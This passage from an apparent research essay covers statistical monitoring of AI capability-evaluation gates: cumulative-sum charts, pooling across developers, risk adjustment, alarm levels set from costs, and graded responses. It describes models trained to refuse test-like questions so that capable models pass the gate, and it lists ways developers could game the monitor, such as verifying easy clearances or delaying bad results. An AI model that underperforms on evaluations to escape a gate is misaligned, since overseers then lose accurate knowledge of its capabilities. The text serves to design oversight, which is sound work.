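A reference set that is too small can lead to the wrong diagnosis. When the set had 50 answers and was re-scored a quarter as often, Li's procedure wrongly attributed a simulated change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 runs on the first dataset.

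For a gate, the reference set would be archived models whose capability is already known from independent evidence. If the current gate clears a capable archived model that it used to flag, its questions, elicitation, grading or threshold have changed. This test would miss decay caused by changes in new models, such as training to refuse test-like questions, because the archived models have not had that training. Repeated tests of one model also provide less evidence than the same number of independent tests. If results on the same model have a correlation of 0.5, ten tests provide about as much evidence as 1.8 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5)).

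#### Pooling across developers

Five developers with four verified clearances a year each would supply 20 a year, enough to detect a shared shift in about seven and a half months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) could already collect some of this evidence. In May 2026 it announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), its earlier partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue, and the agreements allow the government to evaluate models before release. For a pooled chart, developers would need comparable thresholds and would have to share their verdicts and predictions, but not their test questions.

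Pooling helps when the cause is common to all developers, such as leaked questions from a benchmark they all use, but it can hide decay at a single developer. If the share of misses rises from 5% to 25% at one gate in five and stays at 5% at the others, the pooled share rises only to 9%. The pooled sum still falls by about 0.07 per verified clearance on average, so any alarm would come mostly by chance. Li likewise found, with real scores, that a single monitor for all topics never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, while separate monitors for each topic did.

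Separate charts raise more false alarms in total. With four verified clearances a year each, five charts with an alarm level of 3 would together produce a false alarm about every 12 years. Raising the level to 4 would extend this to 34 years, but a developer's decay would take an average of 4.1 years to detect instead of 3.1. Halme and Koivunen describe a compromise in which evaluators keep a cumulative sum for each source and raise the alarm when the total of these sums is high enough. This also works well when the change reaches different sources at different times.

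#### Adjusting for how hard each model is to judge

Hospitals that treat sicker patients have more deaths even if their surgeons are just as good. *Risk adjusted EWMA control chart based on support vector machine* warns that a standard cumulative sum chart may therefore signal a change in the mix of patients rather than in surgical performance. It credits Steiner and others with the first chart that corrects for this. A chart that monitors a gate can mislead in the same way when capable models become more common or more models come close to the threshold.

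In the risk-adjusted chart that Steiner and Woodall describe, each case has its own expected chance of a bad outcome, *p*, and the chart looks for a rise in the odds by a factor *R*. A bad outcome scores log[*R* / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)] and a good one scores log[1 / (1 − *p* + *Rp*)]. A shift from 5% to 25% raises the odds by a factor of 6.33, which gives these scores for three kinds of cleared model:

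| Expected chance of a miss | Chance after decay | A miss adds | A confirmed clearance subtracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (far below the threshold) | 6% | 1.79 | 0.05 |
| 5% | 25% | 1.61 | 0.24 |
| 20% (close to the threshold) | 61% | 1.12 | 0.73 |

A miss on an obviously weak model is strong evidence of decay, while correctly clearing one provides almost no evidence either way. In surgery, the expected risks come from published research or an earlier study. For a gate, they would have to come from audit tests and the few clearances that evaluators verified early on. Evaluators should not keep updating the expected risks from recent misses, because the adjustment would then hide the decay it is meant to reveal.

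### Late results and related models

Proving a miss takes less time than confirming a correct clearance, so evaluators tend to learn about misses first. Suppose a gate clears eight models in a year and is wrong about the second and the fifth. If evaluators add the results in the order the models were cleared, the sum peaks at 2.75 and there is no alarm. If they add results as they learn them and the two misses come first, the sum reaches 3.22 and they raise an alarm that the complete record would not support.

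Evaluators can avoid this by entering results in the order the models were cleared and fixing a deadline for each check, such as 12 months. No result enters the chart before its deadline, whatever the result is. A 12-month deadline adds a year to the detection delay, so for a severe capability evaluators might also keep a faster, unofficial chart and accept more false alarms from it. A similar rule applies to an e-process, where the order of the bets may depend on past results but not on the next one.

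Related models cause a similar error. A developer may base three models on the same pretrained network, and if the gate misses one, it will probably miss the others for the same reason. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for changes in the distribution of each observation given those before it, which is also the right approach here. Once the gate has missed one model in a family, the expected chance that it misses another might be 50%. A second miss would then add only 0.55 to the risk-adjusted chart instead of 1.61. A simpler method is for evaluators to count each family once.

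### Recent work on monitoring AI systems

Sequential monitoring of AI has become an active field. The work mostly concerns products that produce hundreds or thousands of observations, and none of it monitors a capability gate, but several of the results are relevant to gates.

Expensive checks are also the bottleneck in monitoring deployed models. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes an alarm that may lead the operator to stop deployment and retrain the model. Li's main monitor, which belongs to the same family of methods, uses a cheap judge on every item and corrects its results with an expensive judge on a random sample. The equivalent for a gate would be to run an inexpensive audit test on every cleared model and an uplift trial on a few.

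Measures that are easy to compute are safe only with such a correction. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined models that became less accurate as a conversation grew longer. Two automatic measures of quality rose while accuracy fell, because the failing models' replies became more alike and remained coherent from one sentence to the next. An alarm set to trigger when these measures fell would have missed the failure. No detector in the study passed any of its three evaluations.

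Evaluators also have to decide in advance what to watch. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) explains that a fixed measure controls false alarms and detects a shift quickly if it matches the kind of shift that occurs, but may otherwise detect almost nothing. For example, a chart of missed capabilities doesn't track wrong flags. Running several charts covers more kinds of shift, but each one needs a higher alarm level to keep the total number of false alarms the same.

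### Setting the alarm level from costs

Nothing makes 3 the correct alarm level. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm, *D* the cost of leaving decay undetected for one more verified clearance, and *ρ* the chance of decay per verified clearance. The average cost per verified clearance is then approximately

*F* / (average run length) + *ρ* × *D* × (average delay)

The table uses exact run lengths and delays for the 5% to 25% shift, with an assumed rate of one onset of decay per 50 verified clearances. Losses are in units of *D*.

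| Alarm level | Run length | Delay | Cost if *F* = 5 | Cost if *F* = 20 | Cost if *F* = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 (a single miss) | 20 | 4 | 0.33 | 1.08 | 3.08 |
| 2 | 95 | 8.9 | **0.23** | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 246 | 12.5 | 0.27 | **0.33** | 0.49 |
| 4 | 675 | 16.5 | 0.34 | 0.36 | **0.42** |

Of these four levels, 3 is the best if a false alarm is between about 11 and 31 times as bad as one more verified clearance of delay. If it is less than about 2.5 times as bad, evaluators should respond to the first miss and don't need a chart. The ratio may well be that low for biological weapons, where *D* includes the chance of a catastrophe. A higher level is better when false alarms are worse or decay is rarer.

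The calculation treats each further unit of delay as equally harmful, which is doubtful if every generation of models is more dangerous than the last. Halme and Koivunen describe a chart for delay penalties that grow by a constant factor *β* with each observation, which adds log *β* to every score. With growth of 10% per verified clearance, a miss would add 1.70 and a confirmed clearance would subtract only 0.14. The alarm level would then need recalculating, because the old level would produce more frequent false alarms.

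### Graded responses

A false alarm that leads to a re-test is much cheaper than one that halts a release, so a single alarm level for every response would be wasteful. Developers could commit in advance to a series of responses, each with its own level on the same chart:

| Level | False alarm every | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20 verified clearances | Re-test recent clearances with the best available elicitation, and check more of them |
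| 2 | 95 | Widen the safety margin, so that the gate also flags models somewhat below the threshold |
| 3 | 246 | Suspend reliance on the gate, and treat new models as flagged unless independent evidence clears them |
| 4 | 675 | Replace the gate, unless an investigation has found a cause that the developer can fix |

A wider margin works quickly but produces more wrong flags. It also helps only with models that score near the threshold. If a capable model scores 20 on a gate with a threshold of 50 because it refuses the questions, a 10-point margin still won't flag it.

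While the gate is suspended, every new model needs strong safeguards or a separate investigation. That burden gives the developer a good reason to find the cause of the misses. The chart shows only that misses have become more frequent, so evaluators still need new secret questions, re-tests and audit results to learn why.

Replacing the gate is the right response when its test can no longer be trusted, as OpenAI concluded about SWE-bench Verified after auditing it. A new gate has no track record, so the developer should run the old and new gates on the same models for a while.

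These levels apply to the gate as a whole. A single proven miss still requires immediate action on the model involved, whatever the chart shows, and a dangerous enough miss may justify suspending the gate immediately.

### When developers manage the monitor

Once a chart can suspend a gate, a low reading becomes valuable to the developer, and the pressures that distort gates begin to act on the chart. There are several ways to keep it low without improving the gate:

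- Verify easy clearances. On the unadjusted chart, seven confirmed clearances of obviously weak models erase one miss.
- Postpone bad results, or dispute them until the chart has fallen.
- Reclassify a miss as later progress in elicitation.
- Reset the chart often. Steiner and Woodall note that hospitals usually investigate a signal and then restart from zero, which is reasonable if they have found the cause and discards good evidence if they haven't.
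- Raise the expected chance of a miss, so that each miss counts for less.

Most of these have a direct remedy. Having someone outside the company randomly select which clearances to check prevents the first. Risk adjustment also weakens it, because the company would need about 31 confirmed clearances of models with a 1% expected risk to offset one ordinary miss. Fixed deadlines limit postponement, and re-testing with the methods available on the clearance date can settle most disputes about elicitation. An outside body should approve resets and changes to the expected risks.

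The guarantee against false alarms is stronger than the guarantee against slow detection. Shin and colleagues prove that their limit on false alarms holds even if an adversary watches the data and chooses when the change happens, so developers are well protected against unjustified alarms if the assumed error rate is right. The results on detection delay generally assume that observations after the change are independent of those before it, and a developer that reacts to the chart breaks this assumption. For example, a developer that knows the sum is 2.98 can hold back a risky model until a few safe ones have lowered the sum.

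Evaluators could keep the current reading private and make an announcement only when it crosses a set threshold. This would make the chart harder to manipulate, but the public would also find it harder to tell whether anyone is monitoring it. Publishing each reading a year late would be a reasonable compromise.

The monitor also needs to be tested. An outside body could occasionally submit an archived model that it knows to be capable, under a new name, and check whether the verification process finds the capability and records the miss. If the process fails on three out of ten such models, real misses are probably going unrecorded too, and a chart near zero is weaker evidence that the gate is working.
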